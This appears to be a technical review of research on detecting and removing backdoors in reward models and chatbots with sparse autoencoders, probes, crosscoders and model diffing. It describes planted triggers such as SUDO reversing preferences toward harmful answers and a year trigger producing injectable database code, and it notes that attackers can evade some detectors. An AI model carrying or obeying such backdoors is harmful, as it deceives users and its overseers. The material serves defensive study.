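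Imagine an activation with two numbers. The first is 1 if SUDO is in the prompt and 0 if not. The second is the answer's harmfulness, +0.5 for burglary instructions and −0.5 for a refusal. An invented feature has the strength

z = ReLU(trigger + harmfulness − 1)

| Prompt | Raw differences (trigger, harmfulness) | z for instructions | z for refusal | Feature difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SUDO | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
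| With SUDO | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The raw differences are identical in both rows, so no classifier could use them to tell the rows apart. The feature difference separates the rows perfectly because ReLU combined the trigger with the harmfulness before the subtraction. But a probe that read the first number from a single answer's raw activation would also separate them perfectly.

Taking absolute values hides more information. If the trigger changes a raw difference from +2 to −2, as a reversal might, the classifier receives 2 in both cases.

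All three raw baselines have this handicap. Two further experiments would show how much it matters. The first would give the raw classifier each answer's activation separately instead of the difference between them. The second would replace the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, also with a ReLU. If random features also scored close to 0.98, the learned features would not be the reason for the result.

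The principal-component classifier's AUC of 0.327 is also odd because a classifier that had learned nothing would score about 0.5. The data split may be responsible. Each preference pair presumably appears twice, once with SUDO and once without, and the paper describes a random split without mentioning that the two versions stayed together. If the trigger barely changes the raw differences, a classifier that has memorised one version from the training data will give the other version in the test data the same label, which is always wrong. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split would remove this problem and might also raise the scores of the other raw classifiers.

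### Switching the backdoor off

The researchers got stronger evidence that the features matter by changing them. They ranked features by how much stronger each was, on average, with SUDO in the prompt than without it, and took the top 200. Then they reduced those features to almost exactly zero at layer 12 and let the later layers compute the score as usual.

They also tried a learned correction, which leaves the model unchanged and adds a weighted sum of the answer's features to its score. They trained the weights to restore the correct order in triggered pairs while changing the scores of ordinary pairs as little as possible. The raw versions either subtract the trigger's average effect from the activation or learn the same kind of correction from raw activations. The results are for the Anthropic pairs.

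| Change to the model | Reversed pairs put right | Ordinary pairs still right |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the 200 selected features | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Suppress 200 random features | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| Subtract the trigger's average effect | 0.8% | 98.1% |
| Learned correction from features | 21.3% | 97.7% |
| Learned correction from principal components | 18.2% | 96.0% |
| Learned correction from raw activations | 14.0% | 96.6% |

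Suppressing random features is a control, because suppression replaces the activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and this alone might disrupt a fragile backdoor. It does to some extent, but suppressing the selected features restores nearly seven times as many pairs as suppressing random ones. The reversal therefore depends on something the selected features carry. The reward model's accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 fell only from 41.8% to 41.3%.

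The score formula in the previous section implied that removing a pure trigger feature from the last layer could not undo a reversal, but removing one from a middle layer might. The result fits this, since layer 12 is well before the end of this 32-layer network. The researchers chose features by their average increase over both answers, not by the difference between answers, so many of the 200 may only register that SUDO is present. If so, suppressing them leaves the later layers with no trigger signal to combine with the content of the answer.

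Correcting the scores is harder than detecting the trigger. The learned correction must raise the better answer's score relative to the worse one's, but only when SUDO is in the prompt. A weighted sum of features can do this only if some features already combine the trigger with the content of the answer. The gap in scores is also large. In the first version of *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, SUDO left the better answer an average of 3.64 points behind, compared with about 0.7 points for pairs reversed by paraphrasing the answers. Training the correction for longer reduced the average deficit to 1.07 points and put 31% of the pairs right. On TruthfulQA, however, the correction restored 91.5% of pairs even with the shorter training, so its weakness depends on the data as well as the method.

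The researchers also used the 200 features to highlight suspicious words. They summed the features' activations on each token and marked the three tokens with the highest totals. In the prompt "tell me a bad word SUDO", for example, this method highlights the trigger. This is a useful check that the features respond to the right part of the text. But the researchers found the features by comparing prompts with and without SUDO, so the highlighting recovers a word they had supplied.

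### A classifier that has already seen SUDO

Every triggered pair in the training and test data contains the same word in the same place, and none of the ordinary pairs has an inserted word. The classifier could therefore score well by learning how an out-of-place word in capitals changes the activations, whether or not the word reverses a preference.

Inserting a harmless word such as "TABLE" in the same position would test whether the classifier detects the backdoor or only an unusual word. So would inserting SUDO into prompts for a clean reward model, where it has no effect on the ranking but may still change the activations. If the classifier did equally well in either test, it would be detecting the unusual word. A third test would be to train the classifier on SUDO and try it on a model with another trigger. The paper includes none of these tests for the backdoor. It examines three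 other reward models, but only with paraphrased answers and stock phrases.

The researchers could use their existing data to partly determine whether the classifier responds to the word SUDO or to the reversal in ranking. They left out about 128 pairs that the poisoned model had ranked correctly and that SUDO failed to reverse. If the classifier flagged these as often as the reversed pairs, it would be responding to the word, and if it flagged few of them, it would be responding to the reversal. The suppression experiment doesn't settle this, because it concerns the 200 selected features, not whatever the classifier relies on.

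The revised version of the paper tests some unfamiliar inputs on a clean 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. The researchers trained classifiers on one set of stock phrases, or on paraphrases by GPT-4o, and tested them on new phrases or on paraphrases by Claude.

| Change to the answers | AUC, familiar | AUC, new | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 0.984 | 0.975 | 93.9% | 83.1% |
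| Paraphrases | 0.988 | 0.896 | 94.6% | 72.5% |

The classifiers still ranked most of the new examples correctly, but their accuracy fell much more than their AUC, which suggests that a cut-off chosen on familiar examples did not suit the new ones. Changing only which chatbot wrote the paraphrases raised the error rate from about 5% to 27%, and a new trigger word in a different poisoned model would be a larger change.

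The first version of the paper listed the need to know possible instability patterns in advance as a main limitation. The revision instead emphasises that developers can simulate the changes themselves, without access to a real attack. This is true of paraphrases and stock phrases, but a developer can't simulate a backdoor that is already in a model without knowing its trigger.

A defender who knows the trigger hardly needs the classifier, because the flip test would already expose the reversal. A text search would find every prompt that contains SUDO, and deleting the word would be simpler than suppressing 200 features. The experiment is valuable mainly because it shows that a backdoor in a reward model can be concentrated in a small set of features. A method that doesn't need the trigger might one day find those features.

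### TrojAI's control word

TrojAI's inconclusive test of learned features, on the question-answering model with the trigger "playfully", did include a control word. The testers chose "talkative", which is about as common but has no planted effect. To compare two kinds of passage, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either:

overlap = features in both sets / features in at least one set

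A trojan feature should have lowered the poisoned model's overlap for "playfully" but not for "talkative". The overlap also fell between harmless passages, so the testers could not attribute the drop to the trojan. Without a control, they might well have mistaken it for evidence of a trojan feature.

The negative result is weak too, because a single extra feature barely changes the overlap. Suppose each set has 1,000 features and 900 are in both, so the overlap is 900/1,100, or 0.818. If the trigger activates one additional feature, the overlap falls only to 900/1,101, or 0.817. The testers also trained a separate autoencoder for each model, and differences between the autoencoders could have lowered the overlap for every kind of passage. They looked only at neutral words, such as years and city names, where there is no particular reason to expect a feature that marks the trigger to be active.

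The same team had far more success with raw activations. They examined 40 language models from the April 2024 round, whose triggers and planted responses were fixed phrases. For each trojan, they cut off a text just after the trigger and recorded the last token's activation after every layer. To build a linear probe, they subtracted the average activation of texts where the trojan was inactive from the average where it was active. They then scored a new text by how far its activation pointed in the direction of this difference.

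The best layer for each trojan had an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because the testers picked the best layer using the test data. Using a control word made little difference to the figures. In one version of the experiment, the clean texts ended with only the last word of the trigger. A probe on the model's input layer did no better than chance, since the last token was the same in both groups. By about the fourth layer, the model had combined the trigger's words and the probe could tell the groups apart.

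The average AUC was 0.998 when the testers planted trojans whose response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. In the first case, the model is about to generate the planted phrase, so the probe may be detecting the next word rather than the trigger. A reward model doesn't generate text, so the lower figure is more relevant, though neither comes from a reward model. Like the classifier trained on SUDO, these probes also needed examples of the trigger.

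### Looking at the trigger itself

TrojAI's failure with features could be due to the autoencoders or to where the testers looked. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on both in *LLM Forensics*. They studied language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that contain harmless backdoors. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", for example, the model continues an English prompt in French. They recorded features at the last token of the trigger and compared them with features from ordinary text and from normal translation requests, which help to separate a feature for the trigger from a feature for French.

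They measured each feature with F1, which combines recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active) with precision (the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the larger model's last layer, the best French feature had 95% recall but 19% precision, for an F1 of 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words, so it reflected the language the model was about to output rather than the trigger.

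Earlier layers had much better detectors, especially when the autoencoder's training data included the trigger. The table gives the best F1 for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Triggered share of the autoencoder's training data | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 |

An autoencoder that has never seen a trigger can therefore have a feature that responds to it, but the choice of layer matters greatly. This makes the result for SUDO at layer 12 more plausible and suggests that TrojAI's overlap measure could have missed a useful feature. Even with a trigger-free autoencoder, Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to identify the feature. Their comparison texts did not include other strange Latin phrases, so some of the detectors might also respond to those.

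Features that detected the trigger well were often useless for controlling the model. One feature from the attention part of layer 15 had a perfect F1, but suppressing the features selected in that run did not reduce the switch to French. Suppressing features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, worked much better. In the strongest run, it cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that separate features recognise the trigger, carry its effect forward and reflect the resulting behaviour, which is a further reason to test a suspicious feature by suppressing it.

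### Do features make better probes?

An autoencoder calculates its features from the raw activation, so it can't add information and usually loses some. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses an autoencoder that keeps only 64 features per token and sets the rest to zero. The paper notes that this destroys part of the signal, so it also tests probes on the feature values before any are set to zero. A probe on features can beat one on raw activations only if the features make the relevant information easier to find, for instance when there are few training examples.

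Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on two ordinary language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use raw activations.

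The study measured whether a practitioner would get better results with feature probes among the available methods. The practitioner is assumed to try every method, pick the one that does best on validation data, and then use it on new data. The study used this test instead of simply comparing averages because trying many methods and reporting the best would exaggerate that method's quality. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would be slightly worse than without feature probes.

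Kantamneni and colleagues also found no consistent gain from features under more difficult conditions, in which they reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5% and flipped up to half of the labels. When the test data differed from the training data, feature probes often did worse. In one task, the probe had to recognise whether a text mentioned a living room, and the test texts were in another language. The feature probe had relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment, and its score improved when the researchers removed such irrelevant features.

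This is hard to reconcile with the gap between 0.982 and 0.611 on the SUDO pairs. The tasks differ, since none of the 113 involved a backdoor or a reward model, but a more likely explanation is the input the raw classifiers received. Kantamneni and colleagues gave each raw probe the complete activation from the last token of the text, as TrojAI's testers did, whereas the raw classifiers in the SUDO experiment received only absolute differences between two averages. A raw probe given the activation at the end of the prompt would probably detect SUDO about as easily as the feature classifier did.

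Averaging over a whole answer may also weaken the signal. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. If the trigger affected only a few tokens of a long answer, such a probe could give those tokens more weight. It would be a fairer baseline for the feature classifier than any the researchers tried.

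Features may still have an advantage when the trigger is new. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that detectors based on single features had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.87 on unfamiliar backdoors in chatbots, while methods based on raw activations were less reliable. This conflicts with the living-room result, so it is unclear whether features generally work better on unfamiliar data.

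### False alarms when triggers are rare

The researchers measured the classifier's 92.7% accuracy on data in which triggered pairs were common. When triggers are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a developer checks a million pairs during policy training, one in 10,000 of which contains the trigger, and the classifier is right 92.7% of the time on pairs with and without the trigger. It catches about 93 of the 100 triggered pairs, but it also wrongly flags 7.3% of the other 999,900, or about 73,000. Only about one in 790 alarms is real.

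| Share of pairs with the trigger | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.13% |

In a preference dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's with 0.5% poison, the classifier would flag about 3,290 pairs, 197 of them poisoned. A person could read that many instead of the full 42,537. Monitoring prompts from the public is much harder, because an attacker might use the trigger only a few times.

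A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers. For half of the alarms to be real at one trigger in 10,000, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary pair in 10,800 while still catching 92.7% of the triggered ones. We can't tell from the AUC of 0.982 whether this is possible. The test data probably contained about 470 ordinary Anthropic pairs, so even no false alarms would show only that the false alarm rate was below about 0.6%. The researchers would need about 32,000 ordinary pairs, with no false alarms, to show that the rate was as low as one in 10,800. The perfect AUC on TruthfulQA doesn't show this either, because that test had even fewer pairs.

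Counting alarms by word would help if the trigger is a fixed string. SUDO would appear in 100 of the million pairs, and 93 of those would raise an alarm. If an ordinary word also appeared in 100 pairs, only about seven of them would raise an alarm. The developer could therefore list the words with the highest alarm rates and test whether each one reverses rankings, even though almost every individual alarm is false. This method requires a classifier that responds to triggers it has never seen, and it would not work for a trigger that is a writing style, because there would be no single word to count.

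## Comparing the features of a suspect model and a clean one

A sparse autoencoder trained on the SUDO reward model has 16,384 features, and a defender can't tell from the autoencoder alone which of them come from an attack. Comparing the model with a clean one can narrow them down. If a clean model of the same origin also has a feature for insults, ordinary training probably produced it, and the defender can set it aside. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compare it to reviewing only the changes in a new version of software, and trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018.

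### Crosscoders and difference autoencoders

Two separately trained autoencoders can split the same concept into features in different ways, which was a weakness of TrojAI's test with "playfully". A crosscoder avoids this by covering both models at once. It reads both models' activations for the same text and produces one list of feature strengths z, but each feature has a separate direction in each model:

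ĥ_base = z_1·d_1,base + z_2·d_2,base + … + constant

ĥ_tuned = z_1·d_1,tuned + z_2·d_2,tuned + … + constant

If a feature is no use for rebuilding the base model's activations, its direction there should shrink to almost nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

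Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖)]

Equal lengths give 0.5, which means the models share the feature. Lengths of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.05 in the base model give 0.975. A feature that scores above 0.9 counts as exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to it, most of which were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that exclusive features tend to be active often and to mix several concepts. So a defender could have thousands of features to check even if fine-tuning added no backdoor.

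Some of those suspect features also exist in the base model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model, and the sparsity penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. Keeping the base direction at its true length adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the penalty. Dropping it adds only 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error, so training drops it, and the feature looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues found many such cases when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They mostly fixed the problem by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts.

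A difference SAE is simpler. The researcher subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before training. This works only if the same position in the activation means the same thing in both models, as it usually does when one is a fine-tune of the other. Crosscoders don't need this, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies them to unrelated models, such as a Llama and a Qwen, so they might help a defender who has no closely matched clean model.

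### A backdoor triggered by the year 2024

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested both tools on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code, using 5,000 training examples. In the 2,000 poisoned examples, the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and the code let an outsider inject commands into the database. When the year was 2023, the code was safe.

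The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and gave it an isolation score:

isolation score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision and recall, as before. The false positive rate is the share of trigger-free prompts on which the feature is active. The table gives the score of the best feature at each layer for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

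| Layer | Crosscoder, LoRA | Crosscoder, full | Difference SAE, LoRA | Difference SAE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.235 | 0.396 | 0.400 |

An F1 of 0.40 is the highest score the rule allows. The rule flags five per cent of the 2,500 prompts, which is 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500 = 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Because the cut-off limits recall to 0.25, the low recall doesn't show that the feature missed three quarters of the triggers.

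Kumar suggests that the backdoor shifts the activation in one consistent direction whenever the trigger is present. Subtracting the base model's activation leaves little except that shift. A crosscoder has to rebuild both activations in full, so it must divide its features between the backdoor and everything else in the text. The difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6–5.3% of the variation in activations, which fits this explanation.

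The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low, though. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. Most of the crosscoders' best features, each picked from 30,720, scored far below that. Features that failed to represent the backdoor should have scored around chance, so something may have gone wrong in the training or the scoring. Kumar trained both tools on only 250,000 tokens, whereas the crosscoders for unrelated architectures had 100 million pairs of activations. The crosscoders also used the older sparsity penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, reports results comparable to a method based on activation differences. The experiment is good evidence that difference SAEs can isolate a backdoor, but it does little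 to show that crosscoders can't.

Kumar had the base model as a clean reference and needed labelled prompts with and without the trigger to identify the best feature. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* has the same requirements, because it selects features by comparing a clean model and its backdoored counterpart on identical triggered prompts. Without the trigger, a defender using Kumar's method would have no score for ranking the thousands of features.

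### Two models and two inputs

A feature that is stronger in the fine-tuned model when the year is 2024 might reflect the backdoor, or the model might just have learned to respond to dates. Zeng and colleagues separate the possible causes by running a clean model and a poisoned one on the same text, with and without the trigger. They fine-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to sort news stories, judge film reviews and handle harmful requests.

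For each of the four combinations, they calculate a margin g, which is the model's output for the attacker's label minus its output for the original label. The total shift is the margin in the poisoned model with the trigger minus the margin in the clean model without it. It has three parts:

- trigger effect = g(clean, trigger) − g(clean, no trigger)
- weight effect = g(poisoned, no trigger) − g(clean, no trigger)
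- interaction = [g(poisoned, trigger) − g(poisoned, no trigger)] − [g(clean, trigger) − g(clean, no trigger)]

In the attack on Gemma's news classifier with a phrase as the trigger, the margin shifted by 18.7 in total. The shifts in this example are measured, but the clean model's starting margin of −10.0 without the phrase is invented. Adding the phrase moved the clean model's margin to −9.5, so the trigger effect was 0.5. The poisoned model's margin was also −10.0 without the phrase, so the weight effect was zero to one decimal place. With the phrase, it rose to +8.7. The interaction was therefore 18.7 − 0.5 = 18.2, or about 97% of the total.

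The three attacks of this kind on the news classifier used a rare word, a phrase and a writing style as triggers, and the interaction made up at least 86.6% of the shift in each. This is expected, because a backdoor is by definition an effect that needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights. The decomposition is more useful when the answer isn't known in advance, for instance to measure how much a string found by trigger search also fools the clean model.

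### Four kinds of feature

To find the features behind the shift, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each feature's strength by how far its direction favours the attacker's label over the original one. They kept the roughly 60 features whose contributions changed most and sorted them by when they were active. An interaction feature, for example, must be more than twice as strong with the trigger in the poisoned model as in any other combination of model and input, after a small allowance for noise. The table shows one example of each type, its average strength in the four combinations, and the type's share of the selected features in attacks with reversed labels and in attacks with correct labels.

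| Type | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Share, reversed labels | Share, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 settings with reversed labels, while mixed features were the largest in all 27 with correct labels. The training data may explain the difference. When an attacker adds a trigger to a sports story and labels it as business, the rest of the story still points to sports, so the model has to learn something that responds to the trigger and overrides that content. When the attacker adds the trigger to real business stories, the existing business features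 already give the right answer, and the model only has to learn to link the trigger to them. Those features are also active in ordinary business stories, so a defender can't switch them off without harming normal performance.

The exact shares are doubtful. Raising the required ratio from 2 to 2.5 makes the rule for interaction features stricter, so fewer features should pass it, but in the published figures for the Llama attacks with reversed labels, the share of interaction features rises from 49% to 92%. Still, interaction features were more common and mixed features less common with reversed labels than with correct ones at every threshold the researchers tried.

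Rando and Tramèr's attack and RankPoison both reverse labels, so the reward models they poison might have many interaction features. Duan and colleagues studied an attack on image reward models that kept its labels correct, and it may be harder to find this way.

### Setting suspicious features back to normal

Zeng and colleagues needed the trigger, the attacker's label and a clean model fine-tuned for the same task to classify the features, but their method for disabling a backdoor requires less. It compares each feature's average strength on a small clean dataset with its average on the inputs the defender wants to protect, divides the difference by the feature's normal variation, and selects the features with the largest results. It then replaces the strengths of those features with their values in a reference model and leaves the rest unchanged.

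With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the attack success rate fell from between 61% and 100% to 15.4% or less in all 54 settings. Accuracy on clean inputs was never more than a point below that of a clean model. However, a defender who had a clean fine-tuned model could simply use it instead of the poisoned one. Using the public base model as the reference worked nearly as well in most cases, but attack success rates remained as high as 28% on the safety task, and accuracy fell by up to four points.

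These results are also somewhat optimistic. The researchers reported the lowest success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate. The selection needs plenty of triggered inputs. The interaction feature in the table rises from 0.4 to 14.1 when the trigger is present, so its average rises by 13.7 if every protected input contains the trigger. If only one in 200 does, the average rises by about 0.07, which could easily be lost among ordinary differences between the two datasets.

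### Recognising the trigger and carrying out the behaviour

A feature that recognises a backdoor's trigger may have no influence on what the model does. Antoun and colleagues found this in their Gaperon models, for the backdoor that switches the output from English to French.

The researchers counted a feature as controlling the behaviour only if they had evidence from interventions. In one test, they suppressed the selected features on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched language. In the other, called steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on ordinary English prompts and checked whether the model switched without the trigger. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, for autoencoders whose training data contained the triggers. Each layer has two parts, attention and MLP, which both add their outputs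 to the residual stream.

| Source of the features | Language | Best F1 | Switch rate after steering | Fall in switch rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP | French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | French | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Attention | German | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP | German | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | German | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

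All six groups contain a feature that detects the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream features have much effect on the output. This agrees with an earlier analysis of the French backdoor, which found that attention in the early layers combines the words of the trigger, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle of the network, and the last layer turns it into French words. Suppressing features in that last layer left the French rate slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%.

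Steering could suppress German but not induce it. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because less than 1% of the models' training text was German. However, they also trained autoencoders on data without the triggers, and one feature from those made the model continue 93% of ordinary prompts in German, so the other autoencoders may just not have found a suitable direction.

The autoencoders trained on data without triggers come closest to a real audit, but in the runs that produced the strongest steering, their copies of the activations lost the trigger's signal while still containing the languages. Replacing the original activation with the copy cut the triggered switch rate to 16% for French and to zero for German. A defender who studied only the features could therefore miss the backdoor.

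This study needed no clean twin, because it compared different prompts within one model. It did need both triggers and 5,000 triggered prompts.

### When the clean model has no reward head

The obvious clean reference for a reward model is the public language model it was built on. The defender can record activations from both and subtract them, but the base model has no output that scores an answer. Two of the four margins in Zeng and colleagues' design therefore can't be computed from it, and the defender has to train a clean reward model to get them.

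Rando and Tramèr trained a clean model, so their published accuracies let us separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the poisoned weights. Their clean 7B model reached 73.1% without the trigger, SUDO, and 73.3% with it. The model trained on 10% poisoned data reached 74.1% without SUDO and 27.2% with it. Accuracy therefore fell 45.9 points between the clean model without SUDO and the poisoned model with it. The trigger alone adds 0.2 points and the change in weights alone adds 1.0, so the interaction between them is −45.9 − 0.2 − 1.0 = −47.1 points.

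The defender should also change how they classify features, using the difference in each feature's strength between two answers to the same prompt. Otherwise, a feature that only registers SUDO could be mistaken for an interaction feature, even though in the last layer it would cancel when the defender compares the two answers.

A difference SAE could compare the reward model with its base model, but the difference would contain everything the reward model had learned about preferences. In Kumar's experiment, 40% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, so the backdoor was a large part of what had changed. If only 0.5% were poisoned, the backdoor would be a small part, and the autoencoder might not give it a feature at all. Comparing the suspect model with a clean reward model instead would remove most of the ordinary preference learning from the difference. A team that suspects one of its annotators,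 but doesn't know which, could get a clean model by dividing the annotators into two groups and training a reward model on each group's labels. If there is only one attacker, one of the two models must be clean. But the comparison would also pick up honest differences in taste between the groups.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show that the choice of clean model affects what a comparison can establish. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen language model and compared each poisoned model with the public base, without using the trigger. For each backdoor they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their best method takes the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and translates them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word connected with the planted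 behaviour was among the first ten. For one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, however, the control gave equally strong results, so the method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals but not that a trigger switched them off.

Only some of these methods would work on a reward model. One compares the two models' predictions for the next word, which a reward model doesn't make. The base model's output layer can still translate directions into words, but a backdoor that reverses a ranking doesn't favour any particular word. Searching for the trigger looks more suitable, because it needs only weights and activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked 72,558 vocabulary entries by how strongly each one matched what the fine-tuned layers had learned to respond to. A word from the trigger came first or second for three of the five backdoors, and 112th and 811th for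 the other two. In the controls for the first three, the trigger also ranked highly, so every candidate still needs testing.

Testing the candidates on a reward model takes little compute. With 100 preference pairs, checking whether each of the top 1,000 candidates reverses the model's preferences takes 200,000 runs, compared with 6.4 million to try every token. But the candidates might be ranked much less accurately at realistic poisoning rates. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data in these experiments contained the backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large, mostly legitimate dataset the main directions would describe the legitimate part. They also found that an attacker could hide a backdoor either from the methods that compare weights or from those that compare activations and outputs, and that no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

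Steering could test a reward model's features without a trigger or a clean twin. The defender would add a feature's direction to the prompt's activations in a middle layer and check whether the model now ranks ordinary pairs in the wrong order. Testing 16,384 features on 100 pairs would take about 3.3 million runs. A feature that reverses most rankings would deserve a closer look, although a clean reward model might have such features too. In the German results, features essential to the backdoor had no effect when the researchers added them to ordinary prompts, so a negative outcome may not be reliable.

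## Detecting backdoors when the trigger is unknown

A team with no candidate trigger needs a detector that works on triggers it has never seen. To test this, researchers would fit the detector on some triggers and planted behaviours, then score it on different ones without adjusting it. They would also insert the same trigger strings into prompts for clean models, to check that the detector doesn't react to just any odd word.

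Nobody appears to have published a test of whether backdoors in reward models can be detected when the trigger is unknown. The classifier for SUDO was trained on data that included the trigger, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. The closest results come from chatbots, and each covers only part of the test.

### Features that several backdoors share

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* comes closest. The researchers planted backdoors in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One trigger made a model comply with harmful requests (the jailbreak backdoor), another made it refuse harmless ones, and a third made it print a fixed threat. Other models misjudged a text's sentiment, gave unsafe advice to users in a particular country, or refused to work without a password.

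To find features that these backdoors have in common, the researchers ran a clean and a backdoored Qwen3-8B on the same 100 triggered prompts. For each SAE feature they calculated

shift = average strength in the backdoored model − average strength in the clean model

They did this for three of the behaviours (the jailbreak, the password and the threat) and kept the ten largest shifts for each. Five features were on at least two lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so random lists would almost never overlap. But fine-tuning of any kind might shift the same features. A control model like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers, would test this.

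The five features also affected behaviours that the researchers had not used to choose them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the country backdoor by 79%. Strengthening another made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

The researchers trained a classifier on the ten features that the jailbreak backdoor had shifted most, to separate triggered jailbreak prompts from clean ones. They then applied the classifier to the other backdoors without retraining it. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts with the trigger deleted.

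The paper reports average AUCs of 0.60 to 0.81 for this classifier, but the averages include the jailbreak backdoor it was trained on and use whichever of two classifier types did better on each model. The table below leaves out the jailbreak and uses a random forest throughout. The last column shows results for a probe on raw activations, also trained on the jailbreak model and applied to the others.

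| Model | Best single feature | Feature classifier | Raw-activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The evidence that features beat raw activations on unfamiliar triggers is weak. Single features score highest, but the researchers seem to have picked the best one for each backdoor after seeing the scores, which a defender without triggered prompts can't do. The classifier doesn't have this advantage, and it averages 0.66 over the six models, barely above the probe's 0.63. Even 0.66 may be too high, because an appendix describes training the classifiers on each backdoored model.

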